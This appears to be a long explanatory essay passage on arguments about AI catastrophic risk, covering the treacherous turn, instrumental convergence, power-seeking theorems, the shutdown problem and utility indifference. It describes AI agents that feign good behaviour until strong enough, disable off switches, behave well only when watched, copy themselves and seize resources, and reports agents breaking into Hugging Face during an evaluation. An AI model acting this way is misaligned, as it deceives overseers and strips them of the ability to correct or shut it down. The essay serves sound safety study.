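The record nearly rules out the idea that AI is dangerous at every level of capability. But Russell's warning is about machines far more capable than people, and the record doesn't help to decide whether AI can be controlled at any level of capability or only up to some threshold. A clean record was certain under both explanations, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who began by thinking either explanation nine times as likely as the other should still think so.

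A sceptic can fairly claim a little more than this, because AI has become much more capable without a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two possibilities: AI can be controlled at any level of capability, or control fails past some threshold. They think the threshold could equally well lie at any of ten steps of capability. If AI then climbs four of the steps safely, 40 per cent of the possible thresholds are ruled out, and the probability that AI can be controlled at any level rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. In practice, the size of the increase depends on how many steps remain, which nobody knows. The reasoning also assumes that a system past the threshold would cause trouble straight away.

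### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how trouble could follow an improving safety record. In his scenario, driverless trucks sometimes crash and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a sandbox, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. When the researchers let it out, it turns against them.

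Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. A weak agent whose goals conflict with its makers' goals has good reason to cooperate, because they would stop or change it if it didn't. Once it is strong enough to win, that reason disappears. Suppose that the agent values what it gets by cooperating at c and what it would get by taking control at V, and that it gets nothing if it tries and fails. With a chance q of success, it does better by trying only if

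qV > c

If c is 20 and V is 100, the agent cooperates while its chance of success is below 20 per cent and turns on its makers above that, though its goal stays the same. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* lists the ability to resist shutdown as one of the thresholds at which such a turn can happen. Such an agent behaves well partly because its off switch works, so its good behaviour is not evidence that the switch will keep working.

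An AI that behaves well and later turns on people need not have been deceiving them all along. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, so it does both sincerely. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests for hidden intentions would have found none before then, because it had none. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way and accepts being terminated, so that the engineers will place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

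This makes the idea hard to test, because a safe agent and one that is waiting would both be expected to behave well. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares Bostrom with theologians who argue that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a divine purpose beyond human understanding. Both appeal to a superior mind to argue that we cannot infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher sees two possible responses. One is to reject Bostrom's idea as absurd, since it would oblige people to suspect that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already biding its time. The other is to take the idea so seriously that all AI research should stop.

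Neither conclusion follows if we assign deception a definite probability at the start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new agent has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of having an ordinary flaw that shows up in one test out of ten, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe but imitating a safe agent perfectly. If it passes 50 tests, the chance of an ordinary flaw drops to 0.3 per cent and the chance that it is safe rises to 83 per cent. Another thousand tests of the same kind would add almost nothing, because an imitator passes them all. Watson had no means of planning to imitate a safe agent, so the chance of imitation was close to zero and ordinary testing was enough. That chance is harder to dismiss for language models that can often tell a test from real use.

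People can get past this limit only with evidence that an imitator would not produce. They might examine the model's internal workings, or look for earlier models that tried to deceive and did it badly. Bostrom expected an AI to start hiding its thoughts of deception soon after first having them, which is plausible for a single system that improves very fast. But when companies release a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, the first deceptive ones should be clumsy and people should catch some of them. A turn without warning therefore seems less likely than in Bostrom's story, provided that people take the warnings seriously.

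### Why nobody records an extinction

Another objection applies only to extinction. Nobody would be left to look back on human extinction, so every record that people can read is free of it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival therefore cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare.

A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts this in terms of two chances: P, that a past catastrophe happened, and Q, that humans would have survived it. By Bayes' rule, people who exist to ask should expect to find one in their past with probability

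PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this is only about 9 per cent, so people who took the record at face value would greatly underestimate the danger.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that estimates of catastrophic risk are not biased by the fact that only survivors can make them. Much of the disagreement is over whether our own survival counts as evidence. If extinction had been likely, we would probably not be here, so our survival seems to favour a low risk. But anyone able to ask the question was bound to find that they had survived. The dispute matters little for AI, because a disaster that killed millions would have left billions of witnesses, and AI has not caused a disaster of that kind either.

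### AI as a normal technology

The best way to defend the record is to explain why AI might stay under control as it improves, instead of counting years or systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but deny that AI must therefore gain power, because people decide what a system may do, and they decide slowly when mistakes could do serious harm.

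Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have reason to be just as cautious, because one widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even where adoption looks fast, use can be light. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

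Slow adoption leaves time to learn from failure. The essay's example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar machine with a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can control AI without trusting its values or approving each action. Engineers can audit and monitor systems, give each program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

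The evidence for slow adoption is good in medicine and criminal justice but weaker for agents, which large companies are already adopting more widely. A dangerous system can also cause harm before it is widely adopted. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployment.

Developers can learn from faults that appear while the stakes are low, as the literal-minded robot's do, but an agent that behaves well until it is powerful doesn't reveal its faults early. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. These are real advantages, but, as they acknowledge, how much examining the internals helps depends on how the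 system is designed and how much people invest in understanding it.

Multiple safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards fail independently, each one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if an agent gets past all of them in the same way, such as by behaving well whenever anyone is watching, the chance that all three fail is closer to one in ten.

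Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that neither the market nor regulators did enough about social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to its cause. Their case is still stronger than pointing out that no catastrophe has happened yet, because they give a reason to expect that more capable systems will also stay under control. Their case can also be tested, since rapid adoption of AI for consequential decisions would be evidence against it, and they recommend tracking this.

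### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023) that even if AI became dangerous, people might have several chances to step in before it could destroy them. AI needs people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. A superintelligent machine would presumably understand this and protect people, who are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". It could do without them only after someone had automated the whole chain from mines to data centres, which would take a long time, and people could reconsider at every major step. They could also refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

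Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out formally, with five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligent AI at all.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the economy fully.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
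5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

According to this argument, people can prevent the disaster by intervening at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues think that the last four points come too late, because a superintelligence could earn money by trading, manipulate people, and hack into weapons systems. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. A less capable agent might manage only some of these things, so intervening at the later points could still work.

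AI's dependence on people is a better argument against extinction than against loss of control. An AI that needs power stations has a reason to keep their staff alive and working, but this doesn't give it a reason to let them turn it off. Automation may also arrive in steps too small to prompt a decision. A mining company that replaces its drivers one year and its planners the next is making ordinary business choices, and nobody is in charge of the combined effect of such choices.

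Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint looks the most promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They doubt both, because new abilities have often surprised developers and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. OpenAI has since paused some of its training on its own, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). An agreement among all companies is still much harder to achieve than a short pause by one company.

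### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether highly capable AI would have dangerous goals or the power to achieve them. She thinks many useful systems may pursue goals only loosely. A machine built from a huge set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house without searching for strange new ways to keep it tidy. Customers who can't state exactly what they want may prefer such a machine to one that pursues a goal relentlessly. This is plausible for housework, but for long and varied jobs customers also want agents that work around obstacles on their own, and Grace accepts that commercial incentives favour both kinds of system.

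She also argues that taking over the world is worthwhile only for an agent with long-term goals. This matters for the treacherous turn because an agent that cares only about today's task gains nothing by waiting years for a better opportunity. It might still benefit from delaying a shutdown until the task is done.

Intelligence alone may bring little power. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years. Grace concludes that one machine somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single agent, but a weaker one against a takeover by many copies of an agent working together. Grace says that the total amount of AI labour, and how much of it serves the AI's own goals, still have to be measured.

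Grace's most useful challenge compares AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. If the usual argument for AI risk proved that AI would be fatal, it would seem to prove the same about corporations. One can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or report wrongdoing, and who cannot copy themselves overnight. Grace's point is that the argument for AI risk then has to rest on these differences. Corporations are good evidence that people can live with powerful organisations run by other people, but weaker evidence about organisations in which AI agents do most of the work. Grace concludes that extinction or a similar disaster caused by AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good case for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

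### What near-misses add

A count of catastrophes doesn't distinguish a year in which nothing went wrong from one in which people stopped a disaster at the last moment. Will Petillo gives the example of the hole in the ozone layer in the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*. Scientists warned about it, and countries cooperated to prevent the harm. Anyone who counted only disasters would mistake the scientists' warning for a false alarm.

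Near-misses show how often people had to step in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 systems started on a disastrous course in the past 70 years and people stopped every one. No failures in 40 attempts puts a ceiling of about 7.2 per cent on the chance of failing to stop the next. At 40 starts in 70 years, that gives a ceiling on catastrophe of about 4 per cent a year, much the same as before, so counting near-misses does not change how risky the past looks. But it does allow an estimate of the risk if dangerous starts become more common. With ten a year and the same ceiling on failure, the yearly ceiling on catastrophe rises to about 53 per cent.

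The details of a near-miss can also help show whether people can control AI systems at any level of capability or only up to a threshold. Investigators can ask how long people took to notice the problem, whether a safeguard worked as intended or someone was lucky, and whether the system obstructed them. Control at any level becomes more likely if people keep stopping more capable systems as easily as they stopped earlier ones, while a threshold becomes more likely if each new generation takes longer to stop.

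Companies may keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and better monitoring can make near-misses seem more common just because people notice more of them. An agent that was successfully waiting for the right time to act would produce no near-misses. Even so, investigators can learn from accidents far smaller than a catastrophe, as they did from Knight Capital's.

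## Why an agent with a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off

Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well while people can still stop it, assumes that the agent has some reason to avoid being stopped. Many researchers think almost any ordinary task can give a machine such a reason, even if it has no evolved fear of death and nobody has given it one.

### A worked example

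Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works, on a job that lasts 100 steps. There is a 50 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off at step 50. If the agent ignores the switch, its expected score is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75

The agent could instead spend its first 5 steps disabling the switch. It would earn nothing during those steps, but would then score 95 by working through the other 95. An agent that chooses whatever gives the highest expected score therefore disables the switch. The 20 extra points come entirely from work it would otherwise have expected to miss, not from any reward for staying on.

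More generally, suppose the job lasts T steps, the operator has a chance p of switching the agent off at step s, and disabling the switch takes c steps. Disabling it raises the expected score if

p(T − s) > c

The left side is the amount of work the agent expects to lose if it leaves the switch alone. Here that is 25 steps, and disabling the switch takes only 5. The agent would still disable it if the chance of a shutdown were 11 per cent.

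Small changes to the example remove the agent's reason to avoid being switched off. If the job ends at step 50, the agent has no more points to earn when the operator reaches for the switch, and disabling the switch would only lower its score from 50 to 45. If the agent cannot disable the switch, or does not know the switch exists, it works until someone stops it. And if each step lost the agent a point instead of earning one, it would score highest by getting itself switched off early.

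Whether the agent has a reason to disable the switch also depends on how much it values later rewards. The calculation gave a point at step 90 the same weight as a point now, but designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.9, disabling the switch at the start would give up about 4.1 points for an expected gain worth only 0.03, because the extra work is so far away. If the agent waited until step 45, the gain would be worth about 2.9 points, still less than the 4.1 it would give up.

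The objective in the example depends only on completed work, so the agent loses only time by disabling the switch. Much of the disagreement is about whether real agents would have objectives like this.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps the agent achieve its objective. In the example, staying on is an instrumental goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would have such goals. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

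*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, goes through the reasoning step by step. An unplugged chess robot can't win any games, so a future in which someone unplugs it scores very low. The robot therefore adopts the instrumental goal of preventing this. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it adopts the further goal of killing him, because its chess score doesn't penalize murder. The early steps follow the worked example. To kill him, the robot would also have to predict his intentions and plan an attack, and playing chess well requires neither ability.

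Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument and explain it to his friends, while some people at his lectures stood up and screamed. The logic is simple, but people can reasonably dispute how many agents it applies to.

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many different intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.

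Russell relies on this claim in his replies to LeCun, about survival instincts, and to Pinker, who thinks stories of an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Russell says self-preservation will be among the "subgoals of any objective we do build in". The agent in the worked example has no survival instinct and disables the switch anyway, which supports his main point. But "any objective" is too strong, because the same agent leaves the switch alone if its job is short or if it heavily discounts the future. Pinker is right that the choice of objective matters, but an objective can be unsafe even if it doesn't include a lust for power.

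Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, as Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. In the worked example, promoting the goal means raising the expected score. It is harder to say what promotes a goal such as keeping a promise, or whether staying switched on does so.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more damaging objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that an agent may have several goals at once. Even if staying on helps with one of them, it may conflict with another, such as respect for people's wishes. So we can't conclude that the agent will try to stay on without assuming something about which goals it has and how much weight it gives to each.

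He is right about this, and in the worked example the agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives its operator's wishes relative to the job. Suppose the agent also loses 30 points if it tampers with the switch against its operator's wishes. Disabling the switch now yields 65 points, less than the 75 it expects from leaving the switch alone. But if the job lasts 1,000 steps and the possible shutdown comes at step 500, the agent expects 750 points from leaving the switch alone and 965 from disabling it, even after the penalty. Some regard for people's wishes is therefore enough to keep the agent from disabling the switch when little is at stake, but may not be on a longer or more valuable job.

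### How many goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about all possible reward functions instead of relying on examples. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states, each state has a reward, and the agent's action determines the chances of each possible next state. The "off" state is terminal, meaning the agent can never leave it.

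In a simple example, an agent can end up in one of four states: the workshop, the library, the garden or "off". It can stay in any of them indefinitely and cares only about its average reward over the long run, so it heads for the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are set at random in the same way, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. "Off" therefore has the highest reward in a quarter of cases, and in the other three quarters the agent does better by avoiding it.

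Turner and colleagues get a similar result without assuming that chance sets the rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. In a case this simple, with k alternatives to "off", avoiding "off" is best in k/(k + 1) of the assignments.

By the same count, most reward functions favour not ending up in the library. But a robot can pass through the library on its way somewhere else, whereas it can't leave "off", so an agent heading for any other state must avoid "off" altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If moving left gets the player killed by a ghost, thousands of other outcomes are possible only if the player goes another way. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left.

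They describe this as seeking power, in a technical sense. A state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there, on average, across many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in "off" gets 0.5 on average, while one that can still choose the best of three states gets 0.75. An agent can seek power in this sense without the ambition that Pinker finds in stories about AI.

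The theorems have limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state. They apply to agents that always make the best possible choice, in a finite world that they can fully observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so a share of reward functions is not a probability. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward power-seeking.

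The count also depends on how we divide the possible outcomes. In a model with three "off" states and three "on" states, the share would be a half. The result is a good reason not to assume that an arbitrary objective is safe, but we can't infer from it how likely a particular agent is to resist shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later removed one of the limits by showing that an agent need not choose perfectly to tend to seek power. Its decision-making only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect its choices. This matters because no real trained agent is perfect, and developers want agents they can redirect to new tasks.

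### Gallow's objection

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), objects to a step in Bostrom's reasoning, arguing that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it would take time and might fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to make itself more intelligent first, since this would delay the milk. The worked example accounts for this with the cost c, so an agent leaves the switch alone if disabling it takes too long.

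Gallow then asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. For any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is compatible with the result that three quarters of reward functions favour avoiding "off", which comes from comparing "off" with the best of three alternatives. If the library were the only alternative, the chances would be even for Turner and colleagues too. Gallow finds a similar effect, because his random agent tends to prefer actions that leave it more choices later.

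But an agent that prefers to have more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan is to take the safe option immediately, and many plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

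This is a good argument against the claim that agents will protect themselves in nearly every situation. It is weaker against the claim that they will avoid an off switch, because shutdown usually ends all later choices and staying on usually leaves some. Gallow also finds that random agents tend to keep their present desires, so an agent might resist a shutdown if it expected people to change its objective while it was off. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

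Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but does not, on its own, make catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but finds that it often predicts little, because in many situations there is no way to say which of an agent's options gives it more power. The prediction becomes more useful if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

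Random desires are also an odd model of a system that people have trained for a purpose. Gallow acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument. The effect of training on an agent's goals needs separate treatment.

### What training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had fit its training equally well, and the agent behaved as though it had learned the wrong goal.

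Krakovna and Kramar, who work at Google DeepMind, call the goals that fit an agent's training "training-compatible goals". They imagine the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or keep running. None of the states it could reach from there appeared in training, so its training does not determine how much it values any of them.

Suppose that shutting down is the best choice under one training-compatible goal. The proof swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent can revisit. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training. But the agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, while it can collect the other reward repeatedly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave is worth ten times a single visit, so the agent does better under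 the new goal by staying on.

If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this and call for work that relaxes them:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit.
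- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative. Otherwise, returning to a state could be a repeated cost, and shutdown could be a relief.
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- The new situation is so different from training that the agent can't get back to any state it has seen before.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that every goal compatible with a model's training is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Most people would leave it alone, because what they have learned about theft and snakes applies here too, even though they could also steal it or use it to frighten children. If all goals compatible with training were equally likely, each extra option would make leaving the snake alone less likely. Trained models don't behave like that, and one that has learned not to steal garden snakes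 will probably not steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that a model could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same general way.

This objection shows that the n/(n + 1) figure isn't a valid estimate for current models. The proof holds only if training has no effect on how a model behaves in situations it has never met, and the training of current models does have an effect. But the CoinRun agent also generalised from its training, and it generalised wrongly. Its failure still supports the weaker claim that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

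If an agent's training included many obstacles to work around and few shutdown requests to obey, it might treat a shutdown in a new situation as one more obstacle. Thorstad accepts that developers might make models safer by including plenty of shutdown requests in training, but says that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is not evidence that current training lacks them.

### Thornley's three theorems

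Rather than count goals, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks in *The shutdown problem* (2024) what must be true of an agent's preferences for it to leave its off switch alone. Whether DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero stops depends only on people, as with Deep Blue. If an agent knows about its switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. Thornley doesn't claim that such an agent has feelings, only that it acts as if it had preferences.

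Suppose that if the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, there is, say, a 50 per cent chance that someone will press it. The agent can instead try to prevent the press, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or try to cause it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent will choose to prevent the press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the button to be pressed.

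That sounds almost too obvious to need a proof. Its value lies in the conditions, because an agent that meets all of them can leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether someone presses it. In words, the six conditions are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
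- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how a given amount of probability is split between them.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and reasoning back from there to its choice now.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

To do a job well, an agent has to distinguish better results from worse ones. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that an agent that does this finely enough will, in many situations, also have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed.

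According to the Third Theorem, an agent that is patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. In the worked example, an agent that doesn't discount would give up as many as 24 of its 100 steps to disable the switch, but with γ at 0.9, it would not give up even 5. Unfortunately, an agent needs the same patience to complete a long job.

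Soares and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for agents that maximise expected utility, like the one in the worked example. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents. They show that an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions, not that a useful agent must resist shutdown. In an initial look through the conditions, Thornley found none where designers could clearly train a useful agent to break it and where breaking it would also clearly help keep the agent under control.

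### What changes when a person asks

Thorstad thinks the First Theorem leaves out an important factor, the shutdown request. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but when its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather obey. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until a person asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

According to Thorstad, a request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be harmful, since people rarely stop a useful machine for no reason. If the agent cares about people's wishes, the request also gives it a reason to object to tampering itself, because tampering would now mean disobeying someone. Such an agent does not meet Thornley's condition that only the results of tampering matter.

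Suppose the operator in the worked example announces at the start that she will definitely switch the agent off at step 50. An agent that counts only completed work would now score 50 if it accepted this and 95 if it disabled the switch. The announcement has more than doubled its advantage from tampering, from 20 points to 45. But now suppose that the agent's objective also counts harm to people, and that it takes the announcement as a sign of danger. If it puts the chance of an accident after step 50 at 10 per cent and the cost of one at 1,000 points, its expected score from disabling the switch falls to

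95 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −5

An agent that is unsure what people want accepts being switched off because it can gain by letting them decide. Researchers have formalised this idea in the off-switch game.

So Thorstad has found a real gap in the argument, but a request to stop fills it only for some agents. The agent must care more about avoiding harm or obeying than about the work it would lose. If it cares about harm but not obedience, it must also think that the person asking may know something it doesn't. An agent that was certain its work was safe would see the request as a mistake, and would stop only if it cared enough about obeying.

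Thornley argues that it would be hard to make agents that always do what people want, or to train them specifically not to tamper with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. He compares it to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but is not going to eat him. His reply is fair, and it applies better to language models than to chess robots, because developers train them extensively to follow instructions. But it is a prediction about how language models generalise, and only tests can show whether it is right.

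### From ordinary tasks to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that even if many agents would resist shutdown on ordinary tasks, they would not necessarily resist it when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe would ruin many goals. An agent that manages deliveries, for example, needs customers. To extend the argument for shutdown resistance to these cases, one has to assume that the agent cares nothing for people's welfare and wishes, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe.

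None of the theorems fills this gap. Krakovna and Kramar do not claim that shutdown resistance would lead to a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues suggest that the agents in their model would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but admit that they don't yet understand when agents that seek power would take it from others.

Still, an agent doesn't have to benefit from a catastrophe to help cause one. The agent and its supervisors might both misjudge the effects of its actions, and it might keep running while they tried to work out what was wrong. Resisting shutdown can also do serious damage on a smaller scale. Knight Capital was losing money so fast that a router that delayed its engineers by another ten minutes could have cost the firm about $100 million more. Thorstad's objection weakens the case that AI will cause extinction much more than the case for taking shutdown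 resistance seriously.

### Which premises survive

None of the objections refutes the worked example. Even without a survival instinct, an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it knows about the switch, can interfere with it, has more to gain by continuing, and gives the future enough weight for that gain to matter. This doesn't hold if something else in its objective outweighs the gain.

Customers will pay for agents that meet several of these conditions. A company that wants an agent to run a project for a month needs one that understands its surroundings, acts on many systems and values results weeks away. Developers could avoid the problem by building agents only for short tasks, but they would lose those customers.

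The claim that most goals favour staying on holds only as a result about certain models, and it does not give the probability that a particular trained agent will resist being switched off. The assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely fails for language models, because training influences their behaviour well beyond the cases they have seen. Concluding that ordinary resistance would lead to human extinction also requires further argument.

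The premise still in doubt is that nothing else in the agent's objective outweighs the work it would lose if switched off. Thorstad expects that respect for people's requests will often outweigh that loss. Some experiments support him, since most of the tested models complied when clearly instructed to allow a shutdown. As agents take on longer jobs, they will have more work to lose, and their respect for requests would still have to outweigh it. Designers can try to strengthen that respect, or try to build agents that break one of Thornley's conditions and have no preference about whether they are switched off.

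## Designing an agent that does not care whether it is switched off

If an agent gained nothing by staying on and nothing by stopping, it would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Researchers have been trying to design such an agent since at least 2010. People may want more from an agent than that, however. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out four criteria, which Thorstad restates. A corrigible agent should:

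- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves

An agent that doesn't care about its off switch has no obvious reason to make the effort to repair it or to pass it on to agents it builds. A robot lawnmower, for example, might carry on mowing instead of repairing a loose wire to its stop button. Preserving people's control matters most for agents that can rewrite their own software or build other agents.

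### Compensating the agent for stopping

Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference in 2010. It adds a correction to the agent's score whenever someone presses the shutdown button. Let N be the value of what the agent achieves if it keeps working and S the value if it shuts down. The agent then scores

N, if nobody presses the button

S + θ, if someone does

where θ = expected N − expected S

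If continued work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, θ is 9. With a chance p that someone presses the button, the agent's expected score is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (1 + 9) = 10

The agent's corrected expected score is 10 for every value of p, so it can't raise its score by making a press more or less likely. Without the correction, its expected score would be 10 − 9p, and it would gain 3.6 points by cutting the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. The correction can also be negative: if shutdown were worth 12 points, the correction would subtract 2, so the agent would have no reason to provoke a shutdown.

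The correction, θ, has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent finds a way to do work worth 40, θ must rise from 9 to 39. Otherwise, shutdown would leave the agent 30 points worse off.

Soares and colleagues found serious faults in this design. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of them: the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, and it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Both faults follow from the formula. Suppose the button's wire comes loose. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the wire loose and 9.9 if it does the work of fixing it, so it doesn't fix it.

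Now suppose that a robot can move a tank of chemicals in two ways. The careful way is worth 9.5 if the robot finishes and 1 if someone stops it halfway. The fast way is worth 10 if the robot finishes and −50 if someone stops it halfway, because the chemicals spill. The correction for the fast way is then 60, which raises the robot's score for being stopped from −50 to 10. The robot's expected score is 10 for the fast way and 9.5 for the careful way, so it chooses the fast way even if someone is 99 per cent likely to stop it.

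The agent may also build successors without an off switch. If it creates a helper to share the work, fitting the helper with a switch takes effort that doesn't raise the agent's score. It would even remove its own switch if that freed a little space for something useful. Utility indifference removes the agent's motive to fight over the switch but gives it no reason to keep the switch working.

It is also unclear how to give a language model such an objective, because developers shape its behaviour through training and it has no written utility function to which they could add θ.

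### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

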